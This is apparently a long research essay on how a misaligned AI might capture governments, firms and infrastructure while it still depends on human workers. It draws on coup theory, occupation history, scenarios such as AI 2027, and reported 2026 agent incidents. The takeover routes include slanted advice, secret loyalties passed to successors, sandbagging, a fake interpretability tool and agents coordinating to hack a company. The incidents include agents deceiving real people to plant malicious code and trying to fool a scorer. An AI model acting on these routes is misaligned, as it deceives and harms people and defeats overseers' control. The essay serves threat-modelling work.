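Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. A deal that would benefit both sides existed in 62 per cent of them, but an uncaring AI and the people it dealt with reached such a deal in only 37 per cent. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. He warns that these figures depend on the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

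Mohseni's conclusions sound much gloomier than Thompson's, but the two are mostly compatible. Thompson argues that an AI ruling people would stop short of ruining them, and Mohseni argues that they could still end up worse off than they were before it existed.

They disagree more directly about comparative advantage, the idea that a less capable worker can still be worth employing because the more capable one has better things to do. Thompson suggests that a superintelligence might leave zinc production to people and save its computing power for harder problems, such as interstellar engineering. Mohseni accepts that this would give human work some value, but replies that people stay as well off as before only if what they add is worth more to the AI than the resources they need. Mohseni's argument is stronger, because people use land and energy that the AI could use for something else.

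### Evidence from occupied countries

Both models assume that a ruler can make unwilling people run a modern economy. It is easier to believe that a ruler could force peasants to work than engineers, because a tax collector can count sacks of grain, but a resentful engineer can work slowly or make a mistake that nobody will trace. If skilled work required goodwill, an AI that depended on it would have to treat people well.

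The political scientist Peter Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, tested a similar idea about war. Many people believed that conquering an industrial country no longer paid, because its people would resist and its economy would produce little for the conqueror. Liberman studied five occupations or empires:

- Germany in Belgium and Luxembourg, 1914–18
- France and Belgium in the Ruhr and Rhineland, 1923–24
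- Germany in western Europe, 1940–44
- Japan's empire in East Asia, 1910–45
- the Soviet Union in eastern Europe, 1945–89

Liberman concluded that conquerors could exploit modern societies if they were ruthless enough. They could mobilise a country intensively for a short time or control it and "farm" it for longer. Conquerors who were unwilling or unable to use enough coercion failed when they met mass opposition. He estimated that conquerors got about half as much economically from a resentful subject country as they could have got from a committed ally of the same size, which isn't the same as taking half of what the country produced.

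Economic development in the occupied countries helped the Nazis. According to *Vassals can be good for you*, a 1996 review in Times Higher Education, Liberman found that western Europeans contributed far more per person to the Nazi war economy than Poles, Ukrainians, Russians or Greeks did. Western Europe was more productive, and with a few heroic exceptions its people seemed willing to go on collaborating indefinitely. Liberman suggests that if the German army had stayed loyal and brutal and the Allies hadn't intervened, occupied Europe might still have been working for the Nazis when he wrote.

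The reviewer, Alex Danchev, a professor of international relations at Keele University, found the book clever but unconvincing. He objected that Liberman defined profit too narrowly, by counting only what a conqueror gained and spent in the conquered country. Liberman acknowledges that conquest usually provokes other countries. Germany's invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the First World War, Japan's expansion led to war with the United States, and Soviet control of eastern Europe led to the creation of NATO and an expensive arms race.

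Danchev's objection is a good one about human conquerors, but it would hold for an AI only if someone outside the AI's control noticed the takeover and was strong enough to respond. An AI that had captured one country might face a coalition of other countries, but one that had captured all the major powers would not. Its position would resemble the one Liberman imagined for a Nazi Europe that nobody came to liberate.

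The comparison has other limits. The occupiers had their own soldiers and police, whereas an AI without robots would need people to enforce its orders, though it could monitor workers far more closely than any occupying army could. Only the Japanese and Soviet empires lasted for decades, so there is less evidence about long-term exploitation than about exploitation during a few years of war. The occupied economies also mostly produced things like coal, steel and machinery, which are easier to inspect than the work of maintaining a chip factory. Liberman's cases are good evidence that skilled people will keep working for a ruler they hate, but weaker evidence that they would do the most delicate work well.

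Rulers have not always looked after the workers they needed. During 1941 and early 1942, Germany let about two million captured Soviet soldiers die, mostly from hunger, cold and disease. It then forced Soviet civilians to work in Germany because it was short of labour. The German government stood to gain from the prisoners' work, but its ideology and its expectation of a quick victory mattered more. An AI could make the same mistake if it was overconfident about how soon it could do without people.

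### What the models leave out

Thompson's taxing AI has no rivals, but people might be better off if there were several such AIs. Thompson finds that a patient AI takes less, to keep people from leaving, if they can move some of their production to another AI's territory. Mohseni gets a similar result when AIs bid for people's cooperation. With θ at 0.5, competition in the example could raise the human share from 0.1 to as much as 0.5, and human welfare from 0.33 to 0.86, well above its level before AI.

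Both results require people to have a real choice. But a chip factory can't easily move, and a government can close its borders, as East Germany did in 1961 when it built the Berlin Wall to stop its citizens from leaving. The AIs might also collude. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or several models run by one developer, might bargain as a single party.

Rivalry would be much worse for people if several AIs could take from the same population. Each would have little reason to hold back, because its rivals would take whatever it left. This is Olson's world of roving bandits, and it could be worse than rule by a single AI. Thompson argues that people would still have some protection, because they could refuse to produce more than they needed to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing. An AI that wanted more would have to pay them in advance, which it would do if it was patient enough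 to wait for delivery. He takes the idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

Refusing to produce a surplus would require millions of people to act together, but Thompson treats humanity as a single player. Olson explains why large groups usually fail to do this. Each person who resists suffers all the consequences but gets only a tiny part of the benefit, which is why brutal dictators can stay in power for a long time. A worker who refused to produce a surplus would go without pay while others accepted it. Mohseni similarly argues that competing suppliers undercut one another, so people have leverage only if they jointly control something the AI can't get elsewhere.

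Time pressure could also change an AI's behaviour. An AI that expected a rival to overtake it within a year would have little use for a healthy, well-educated workforce in twenty years. It might not confiscate people's property, but it could work them to exhaustion, stop maintaining anything that didn't serve its immediate needs, and spend everything on robots and computing. Liberman distinguishes between mobilising a country for a short time and farming it. Germany mobilised western Europe because it was fighting a war, and an AI in a race might treat people the same way even if it would have preferred to farm them.

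Some researchers have proposed making AIs safer by training them to care only about the near future, since they would then have less reason to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful AI with a short horizon would take as much as it could immediately. Short-sightedness probably makes an AI less likely to take power, but people would be worse off under a short-sighted AI that had power anyway than under a far-sighted one.

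An AI would also need some people more than others. Thompson's model treats everyone alike, but Mohseni gives an example where a small elite controls something the AI depends on. Even if the AI doesn't care about people, the elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent. Everybody else falls behind much sooner, because Mohseni assumes they have less bargaining power and would lose more from a breakdown.

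Neither model deals separately with people who can't work. Olson's ruler protects his subjects because they pay taxes. That gives him a reason to protect children, who will pay taxes later, but no direct reason to protect the many elderly and seriously ill people who never will. An AI might still look after them, because workers care about their families and might stop cooperating if their parents were left to die. It could also hold those families hostage.

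Finally, in both models the AI rules people openly or bargains with them as a recognisable party, whereas an AI that had captured institutions might keep its role secret. Olson's theory suggests a motive for secrecy. People invest most when they trust that nobody will seize what they build. A dictator can't fully earn that trust, because no judge can overrule him if he breaks a promise. Olson thinks that only secure democracies can make people confident that their rights will last for generations. An AI that ruled openly would have the dictator's problem. If it ruled through an elected government and courts that seemed independent, people would go on saving, building factories and training for long careers, and there would be more for it to take.

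## How could an AI gain control of governments, firms and infrastructure that keep running?

An AI that ruled through elected governments and ordinary courts wouldn't need to hold office in them. Sienicki and Sienicki treat human influence as people's practical ability to use their institutions to shape the goals that matter, challenge decisions and change the rules under which AI operates. People can lose that ability and keep their formal authority. A minister may still sign every order when she can no longer find out what the alternatives were or get anyone to act on a different order. An AI therefore controls an institution if the institution's nominal leaders couldn't overrule it. This may not be visible until they disagree with the AI, because before then it may seem to be only a very good adviser.

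What the AI would need to control depends on the institution. People obey governments, firms own property and sign contracts, and infrastructure provides services that a modern society can't go without for more than a few days.

### Governments: advice, paperwork and appointments

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the most detailed published picture of a captured government. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems develop goals of their own. In the "race" ending, senior members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders get access to OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-5, in December 2027. Almost all of them talk to it for hours every day, and officials who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do. Agent-5 influences its users by slanting its advice and arranging exchanges of favours between politicians.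 It mostly follows the rules, and considers something like blackmail only when it is extremely sure that nobody will catch it.

The president and Congress still appear to be in charge, and legally they are. But the AI learns what everybody is planning and gets a chance to influence each decision before the officials have discussed it with one another.

Advising people gives an AI little control if it has competitors, because a senator who consults several independent systems can compare their answers. It gives much more if one system advises everybody, since any colleagues the senator checks with will have heard the same thing. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, includes a scenario in which most officers in an army rely on the same AI adviser because it is the best one available. Plotters hack it and use it to tell all the officers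 at once that the army supports their coup. The report recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers would help less if their AIs made deals with one another, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*.

An AI that controlled the paperwork would also have power at lower levels of government. Kulveit and colleagues expect that politicians may appear to make the decisions but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. An oversight board might need more AI to understand the work it was checking. Governments also have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. Forethought warns that cheap AI labour would let a leader use these powers selectively against political opponents. An AI that handled licences, inspections and tax cases could do the same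 without the leader knowing, while ministers still answered to parliament for decisions they had not reviewed.

An AI could also influence appointments it has no authority to make, for example by drawing up shortlists and summarising candidates' records. Human staff limit what it could achieve this way. In *AI 2027*, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off after intense protests from employees. Forethought points out that officials can also refuse orders, interpret them loosely or report them to the press. Replacing an official with an AI system removes someone who could resist in these ways, which matters most in bodies that exist to restrain the government, such as electoral commissions.

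### Force, and why coups need willing people

Advice and paperwork give an AI control over a government only while soldiers and police obey that government. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied how rulers lose that obedience, using data he compiled on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and 300 hours of interviews with participants.

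Singh argues that coups are *coordination games*, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. According to *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz in The Strategy Bridge, he models them on the "battle of the sexes", a standard game in which two people prefer different evenings out but would rather go out together than spend the evening apart. Earlier writers had compared coups to battles, which the stronger side wins, or to elections, which the more popular side wins.

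A simplified version shows why beliefs matter so much. Suppose an officer gains *b* by joining a coup that succeeds, loses *c* by joining one that fails, and loses *d* by opposing one that succeeds. Opposing a coup that fails leaves him where he was. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, he does better to join when

*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c* + *d*).

With invented values of 2 for *b*, 6 for *c* and 4 for *d*, he joins if he thinks the coup has more than a 50 per cent chance of succeeding. If he dislikes the plotters too much to gain anything from their success, *b* is 0 and the threshold rises only to 60 per cent. In either case, a radio broadcast that raised his estimate from 30 to 80 per cent would change his decision. This is why plotters rush to seize broadcasting stations. Singh advises them to announce that they have already won rather than explain their cause.

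The same reasoning helps explain why the 1991 Soviet coup failed. The plotters had far more military power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that the plotters were decrepit generals whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

Singh probably underrates loyalty and ideology. Orbach (2017) objects in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that seven of the eight coups Singh studied closely took place in Ghana. He describes a revolt in Japan in 1936 in which senior officers were divided until the emperor ordered them to crush it. After that, no one with influence could support the rebels, because even the rebels held the emperor's authority sacred. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a major television station, as Singh would have recommended,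 but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone. Esen and Gumuscu (2017) found that his supporters in the streets helped isolate the plotters and keep them away from strategic sites, and that the opposition parties' united stance denied the plotters political and media support. Rabinowitz adds a case from Singh's own research, a 1967 coup in Ghana that collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters.

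These cases show that people's loyalties affect which claims about the likely winner they will believe. They do not contradict the part of Singh's theory that matters most here, that a seizure of power needs many armed people to go along with it, each watching the others.

This is a serious obstacle for an AI that tried to take power openly. Few soldiers would want to be ruled by a machine, and each would expect most of the others to feel the same way. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI would have to rule secretly through human puppets because nobody would be happy with an AI takeover. Capture avoids the obstacle because an officer never has to choose a side. His orders come from his usual superior, in the name of a president he may have voted for. In Japan the rebels lost because the emperor spoke against them, and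 an AI that drafted a trusted leader's orders would benefit from that kind of loyalty.

Agent-5 in *AI 2027* reasons similarly. It could plausibly launch an overt coup at the end of 2027, but people could probably still "pull the plug". It cares much more about succeeding than about speed, so it prefers to work within the existing political system for a few more years. This is a good argument for capture only if the AI doesn't expect anyone to replace it in the meantime.

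Robot soldiers that reliably obeyed one commander would follow orders in a coup regardless of who was likely to win. Copies of the same AI system could also predict one another's choices far better than officers can. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. An AI would therefore need to control a fairly small automated force, not a fully automated army.

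An AI that still needed people might be able to overpower them, because replacing a few battalions is a much smaller task than replacing the tens of millions of people who keep data centres running. However, a small force could hold a capital only if the rest of the army stayed in its barracks, and human soldiers would have much less reason to stay there if they knew they were facing an AI.

### From a human plotter to an AI acting for itself

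Forethought's report is mainly about people who use AI to seize power. Its central argument is that even dictators rely on others today, because soldiers, civil servants and workers can all refuse to cooperate. It identifies three ways in which advanced AI could remove this restraint:

- *Singular loyalty*: AI systems that replace soldiers or officials openly obey one leader.
- *Secret loyalty*: institutions adopt AI systems that have a hidden allegiance to somebody else.
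- *Exclusive access*: a few people control much better AI than everyone else has for strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

Secret loyalty is the easiest route to adapt to an AI that acts for itself. In Forethought's version, a chief executive orders the company's AI researchers to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to its successors, and eventually the army buys systems descended from them. If a misaligned AI took the executive's place, nobody would have to give an incriminating order. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4.

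Unlike systems loyal to a chief executive, the AI would have to work out how to give a successor the goals it wanted, a problem its own developers had failed to solve. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has 300,000 copies working on this at sixty times human speed, but it still postpones most of the questions about what its own goals are. A weaker system might decide that building a successor was too dangerous. The AI's copies would also have to have the same goals, whereas the executive's systems would have one definite person to serve.

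Singular loyalty would not work in the same form, since no government would buy soldiers that openly obeyed an AI. But a president who replaced officials and soldiers with systems he believed were loyal to him would also remove the people who might have refused to serve the AI. Forethought briefly considers this case, in which a coup that relied on secretly misaligned AI might succeed for a while, until the systems took power from the person who launched it.

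Human plotters would therefore be useful allies for a misaligned AI, because they hold positions of authority that an AI lacks. A head of state can demand that military robots follow the orders of the commander-in-chief, and a chief executive can demand unrestricted access to a new model on the grounds that it would raise productivity. An AI would need such a person to make these demands on its behalf, and the person would not have to realise that they would benefit the AI.

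An AI would partly have the advantage of exclusive access, because it could always use its own abilities and could conceal them by deliberately doing badly in tests. This advantage would shrink if rival companies had equally good systems that didn't share its goals. Forethought thinks there will probably be fewer leading projects, because costs are rising, governments may merge projects, and the first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead.

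One of Forethought's military routes to a coup would be of little use to an AI that still needed people. In it, a company with a huge robot workforce secretly builds an army of tiny drones, with no human employees to report it. An AI that could run such factories without help would already be close to self-sufficiency. The other military routes exploit a flawed chain of command, secret loyalties or hacking. They require armed robots, but could begin while people still mined the metals and maintained the factories.

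Forethought also warns that strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing once AI could replace the strikers. An AI that still needed human workers would remain vulnerable to both. Workers could shut down the power stations, but only if enough of them knew they were working for an AI.

### Firms: decisions, money and contracts

A firm's directors depend on its managers for most of what they know about it. Controlling a firm therefore consists largely of deciding which options and results reach the directors. In the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 has significant control over the daily operations of its developer, OpenBrain, by September 2027. It also runs the company's cybersecurity, because it is the company's best hacker. When tests suggest that Agent-4 is deceptive, safety researchers ask a committee of company leaders and government officials to stop using it. A rival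 is two months behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to continue.

Agent-5 later uses the company's messages and emails to learn what evidence would make the committee order a halt, and makes sure none appears. It also builds a fake tool for reading an AI's internal processes, which gives correct results in every test but wrongly classifies Agent-5's thoughts as harmless. By mid-2028, the directors still have their seats, but their votes no longer affect anything Agent-5 cares about. Although it still needs permission for high-level decisions, the people in charge almost always accept its recommendations.

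A real firm has some checks that this story leaves out. Its bank has a record of the money in its accounts, its customers know what they received, and an outside auditor can visit a warehouse. These checks work because the information doesn't pass through the managers. An AI that had captured one firm couldn't easily falsify all of this information, but it could pass the checks by behaving honestly in everything they covered. For example, the bank and the auditor wouldn't be alarmed if the firm made a profit, paid its bills and bought a great many computer chips.

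Such a firm could own land and servers on the AI's behalf, hire people, lobby, and sign contracts that courts would enforce against the other party. Most importantly for an AI that needs people, the firm could direct their work. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China set up special economic zones in which AI acts as the central planner. Workers come for the extraordinary pay, and Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to guide them through every detail of building the factories. Agent-5 doesn't have to threaten the workers or tell them anything about its goals.

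Shareholders might not notice that they had lost control if they measured their power by the value of their shares. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes investors who own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to affect the world. Their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would force firms to give AI this much authority, because AI would make faster and better decisions about investment and suppliers, and firms that insisted on close human supervision would fall behind. This argument is convincing for routine decisions but less so for the power to dismiss the AI, which a firm can keep without slowing those decisions down. That power would be of little use, though, if the firm no longer employed anyone who could do the AI's job.

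### Infrastructure: work that nobody else can take over

On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano imagined a society that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". People who wanted to reverse the change would have no other way of getting the work done, and the AI systems, which would be much more powerful than people, could stop them. In infrastructure, people can be left without an alternative long before AI is strong enough to stop anyone.

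Suppose a company lets an AI run the control room of an electricity grid, and the engineers who worked there retire or find other jobs. The company still owns the grid, and the regulator can still order it to switch the AI off. But training new staff would take months or years, and the country needs electricity in the meantime. The AI controls the grid to the extent that switching it off would do more harm than the company would accept. The defence ministry in *Signals in the Noise* was in a similar position with its supply system.

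Running the grid would also reduce people's leverage over an AI, which comes partly from their ability to cut off its electricity. An AI in the control room could decide who lost power in an emergency. Carrying out a threat to black out the whole country, however, would hurt a dependent AI nearly as much as killing the engineers, because its data centres would need electricity and it would rely on human crews to repair lines and transformers. Control of infrastructure would therefore protect such an AI from removal better than it would help it to make demands.

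An AI's dependence on people also affects which of the two endings in the second part of *What failure looks like* is more likely. That part describes AI systems that seek influence and begin by being useful and harmless because this is the best way to gain it. In the violent ending, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes some automated systems fail, their failures trigger others, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because they now care more about who will hold power after the catastrophe. In the "bloodless" ending, leaders discover that they don't control their own institutions. For example, an automated army ignores a general's order, and the attempt to respond fails in the same way.

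AI systems that still needed people would have a strong reason to prefer the bloodless ending to the violent one, since they might not survive the collapse of the economy that maintained them. But Christiano's account doesn't require the systems to plan together, and several systems, each protecting its own position, could cause a collapse that none of them wanted.

### Four scenarios compared

The table compares these stories with the scenario in which an AI rules one country first, and with a fourth from a post on an AI safety forum. In the fourth, which I'll call the handover scenario, people give AI systems power without any deception. None of the four is evidence that the events in it will happen.

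| Scenario | How AI gains control | Who still appears to be in charge | When AI can manage without people | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country first | It advises a politician who wins an election, runs an electronic government or helps to stage a coup | Human figureheads | After about a year of robots building robots | Biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones kill most people |
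| *AI 2027*, race ending | It deceives its developers, then advises officials from December 2027 | The president, Congress and company managers | Around the end of 2029, after a rapid expansion of AI-run factory zones | Biological weapons kill almost everyone in mid-2030 |
| Handover | People automate nearly all production over one to ten years, then retire | Leaders who keep their titles | Before people hand over power | AI values drift until the systems stop obeying; people lose their say or die out |
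| *What failure looks like*, second part | Systems that seek influence make themselves useful throughout the economy | Officials and generals | Not specified | Automated systems fail together in a crisis, or leaders find that nobody obeys them |

Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described. Christiano acknowledges that any precise vision of catastrophe "will necessarily be highly unlikely". The similarities between the scenarios are also weaker evidence than they seem, because their writers work in the same small field and read one another's work. The scenarios are most useful for checking whether the steps fit together.

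The weakest step in the one-country scenario is building the robots, which must eventually form an economy comparable to the whole world's. By the scenario's own account, this could be difficult to hide. *AI 2027* has a better answer, in which the AI doesn't have to hide its factories because the American and Chinese governments each build them out of fear of the other, and investors put in trillions of dollars. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, the AI systems rule openly, and the surviving people don't notice the construction of a self-contained robot economy because they no longer have the power to investigate matters of national security.

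The weakest step in *AI 2027* is that every human check fails. The scenario seems to accept that this isn't inevitable, since it has a second ending in which two committee members vote differently and reverse the 6–4 decision. OpenBrain then cuts the shared memory that connects the copies of Agent-4, questions them separately, and shuts Agent-4 down after the copies contradict one another.

Only the one-country scenario and *AI 2027* clearly describe an AI that gains control while it still needs people. In both, that need explains why the AI waits before it kills anyone. In the handover scenario, people give up power after their work has lost most of its value. That scenario is a warning about what might happen once AI no longer depends much on people, and gives little indication of how a dependent AI would behave.

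### Deliberate capture and drift

The handover scenario also involves no plot, like the process Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people for two reasons. One is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other, which is easier to overlook, is that these systems can't work without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and for over a century about 60 per cent of the country's output has gone to paying workers. Businesses that ignored what people wanted would have few customers and no staff.

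If AI did most of the work, people would have less influence over firms and governments. Strikes would matter less, and households would have less to spend. Governments that taxed AI companies instead of citizens would have less reason to educate their people or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live off oil revenues, which tend to be less accountable. Attempts to repair one system could damage another. For example, if the government supported everyone who had lost their job, it would gain economic power over the voters who were supposed to control it. People might be richer than ever while this happened, and elections might continue.

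This process depends on people becoming less necessary, so it would be weakest while an AI still needed them. Deliberate capture could happen during that period, because it requires people to keep working while either not knowing whose goals they serve or being unable to change that.

The strongest reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people would still own the companies, vote in the elections and instruct the AI systems. Shareholders would receive the profits and could spend them as they liked. If voters were becoming poor while companies built ever more data centres, a politician could win by promising to stop it. People could also ask their AI systems where this was leading and how to prevent it.

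Davidson makes a version of this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepts that AI could remove an important restraint on culture, which until now has had to keep people productive and therefore alive, and that power might become extremely concentrated. But he thinks the few people who held power would have strong selfish reasons not to lose it completely, and that Kulveit and colleagues don't explain concretely how they would lose it. He can imagine all humans losing power even if developers had learned to make AI do what they intended, but he guesses that this is about ten times less likely.

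Davidson's reply is persuasive about the people at the very top of society. Competition can push a company to automate its purchasing, but it is harder to see how it would make every owner and head of state give up the power to overrule their own obedient machines. The reply is much less reassuring about everybody else, who could lose their influence to those few people. It also depends on the machines being obedient, and Davidson grants that competition could make misaligned AI much harder to deal with.

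A similar dispute surrounds the handover scenario, in which AI systems are nearly aligned at first and their values change later. Its writer thinks this is somewhat likely, but puts the chance below 50 per cent, partly because people could use AI to see the danger coming. A critic asked why systems that cared about serving people wouldn't make sure their successors cared too. The writer answered that people have never managed to stop their values from changing between generations. The critic replied that developers can design and monitor an AI far more closely than parents can a child. That seems right when developers make the effort, but a company racing its competitors might not.

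Drift and capture differ in what would happen if people tried to reverse them. An AI system that had taken over a ministry's work through drift would hand it back if the minister insisted, even if the handover was slow and expensive. A system that had captured the ministry would try to change the minister's mind, mislead her or have her replaced. Christiano warns that the two may be hard to separate, because a system that pursues a badly chosen target can resist correction without any larger ambition. For example, a law enforcement system that is supposed to reduce complaints might learn to suppress them, and then to defend itself against anyone trying to shut it down.

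Drift could also make capture easier. Companies and governments would install AI in control rooms, accounts departments and ministries for their own reasons, and for years it might do what they wanted. A misaligned successor, installed as a routine upgrade, would then start with more control than any plotter in Singh's data had before a coup.

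## Can today's AI systems do what a takeover of institutions requires?

An AI with that much access would still need the skill to turn it into control. Forethought's list of dangerous abilities (strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design) covers what would most help human plotters, who already have names, careers and legal rights. An AI acting for itself has none of these. To capture institutions, it would have to:

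- persuade officials and managers to make decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made
- deceive people who might stop it
- cooperate with other AI agents without a person directing them
- hold positions in which people act on its work without judging it

Experiments and investigations from 2025 and 2026 provide direct evidence about persuasion, deception and cooperation. The evidence about positions of trust is more limited, although capture would depend on them most.

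### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI could change people's minds better than skilled humans. Most of them work at the University of Oxford or the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. They recruited 6,923 people online to be persuaded and ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026.

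Three of the experiments were about political opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the table gives shifts in opinion relative to that group, in percentage points.

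| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they caused | Extra shift caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had a good opportunity to do well. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching was another eight hours with a tool that showed them how the AI had argued and what it would have said in their place.

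AI's advantage came from the speed and length of its replies. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. AI did no better than the debaters when it was limited to human speed and length. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without those limits and 12 with them. Conversations with more claims changed opinions more, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones.

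In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. They increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and AI increased them by about 21 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on new donations after four and a half months.

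An official would probably be harder to sway than these participants. AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. Participants also heard from only one persuader in each conversation, whereas a minister weighing a decision hears from colleagues, lobbyists and opponents. If she accepts only one-page notes, AI can't write at the length that made it more persuasive than a good debater. Getting a minister to dismiss a general she trusts is also harder than getting a stranger to think better of a policy in a survey.

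However, an adviser doesn't need to change anyone's mind for ten months. If an official signs a contract the same afternoon, it stays signed after the effect of the argument has faded. An AI adviser could also talk to the official every day, like Agent-5 in *AI 2027*. If the lasting effects of separate conversations added up, ten of them might move somebody by 19 points, but the later ones might just repeat arguments the person had already absorbed. Hackenburg and colleagues list whether the effects add up among the questions for future research, and it matters more for capture than whether AI can beat a debating champion in a single conversation.

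In all these experiments, the researchers also told the AI what to argue for and gave it a strategy that had worked before. The results are evidence of what AI can do when given a goal, but they leave open whether it would use the same skill for a purpose of its own.

### Deceiving people in the real world

AISI has seen an agent choose deception without anyone suggesting it. In July 2026 AISI was testing seven AI models as agents in a cybersecurity challenge on simulated computer networks. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the 122 runs went beyond the simulation and took 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

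In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer changes to. It researched the people who maintained the project, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its change. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run what it had sent. AISI has found no evidence that any of this caused real harm.

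According to AISI, the agent deceived people because that looked like a way to solve the challenge. AISI says this kind of deception had been largely theoretical until recently.

The conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse, and it hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but in others an agent misbehaved even with the instructions it needed. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included at least one of the 19 actions, but most came from one agent's sustained effort, so they are not 19 independent cases. AISI doesn't know when the agent understood it was dealing with real people rather than characters in an exercise.

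The maintainer succeeded by taking ordinary care with code from strangers. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. An AI inside a ministry would meet less suspicion than a stranger on the internet, because the staff would expect its drafts and wouldn't need to be tricked about where they came from. False identities would be more useful earlier, when an AI still had to find money, servers and human helpers.

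### Cooperation among agents

One agent in AISI's tests posted public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. In the same month, agents at OpenAI cooperated on a much larger scale when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), explains that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks, intending them to work in isolation. By one estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in the task set are impossible to break into in the way the rules require. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat,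 and some of them found a place where they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents divided up the work much as people would. The one that started the board handed its notes to a newer agent that could run for longer, which then organised several large projects. While it was active, the newer agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Other agents recruited those that had nearly used up their computing allowance, pressing them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own results but teach the group something. The agents developed conventions for claiming tasks and for telling one another to stop, and when impersonation became a problem, they found a way to sign their messages. Sometimes the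 cooperation broke down into conflict. Still, Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with much more time.

According to the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, most agents on the board joined the attack quickly. On the morning of 11 July, about 20 per cent of the active agents were taking part. After one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, the proportion rose to more than 90 per cent. The army officers Singh describes behave similarly once they believe that a coup will succeed, although they are risking their lives. The agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but they thought it would help the group's research and tended to help their "peers". At least one agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

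Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked a company mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make it accept a dishonest result. The agents had already worked out the answers to their tasks, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in a forbidden way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had. An AI that was similarly mistaken about its need for people could do far more damage.

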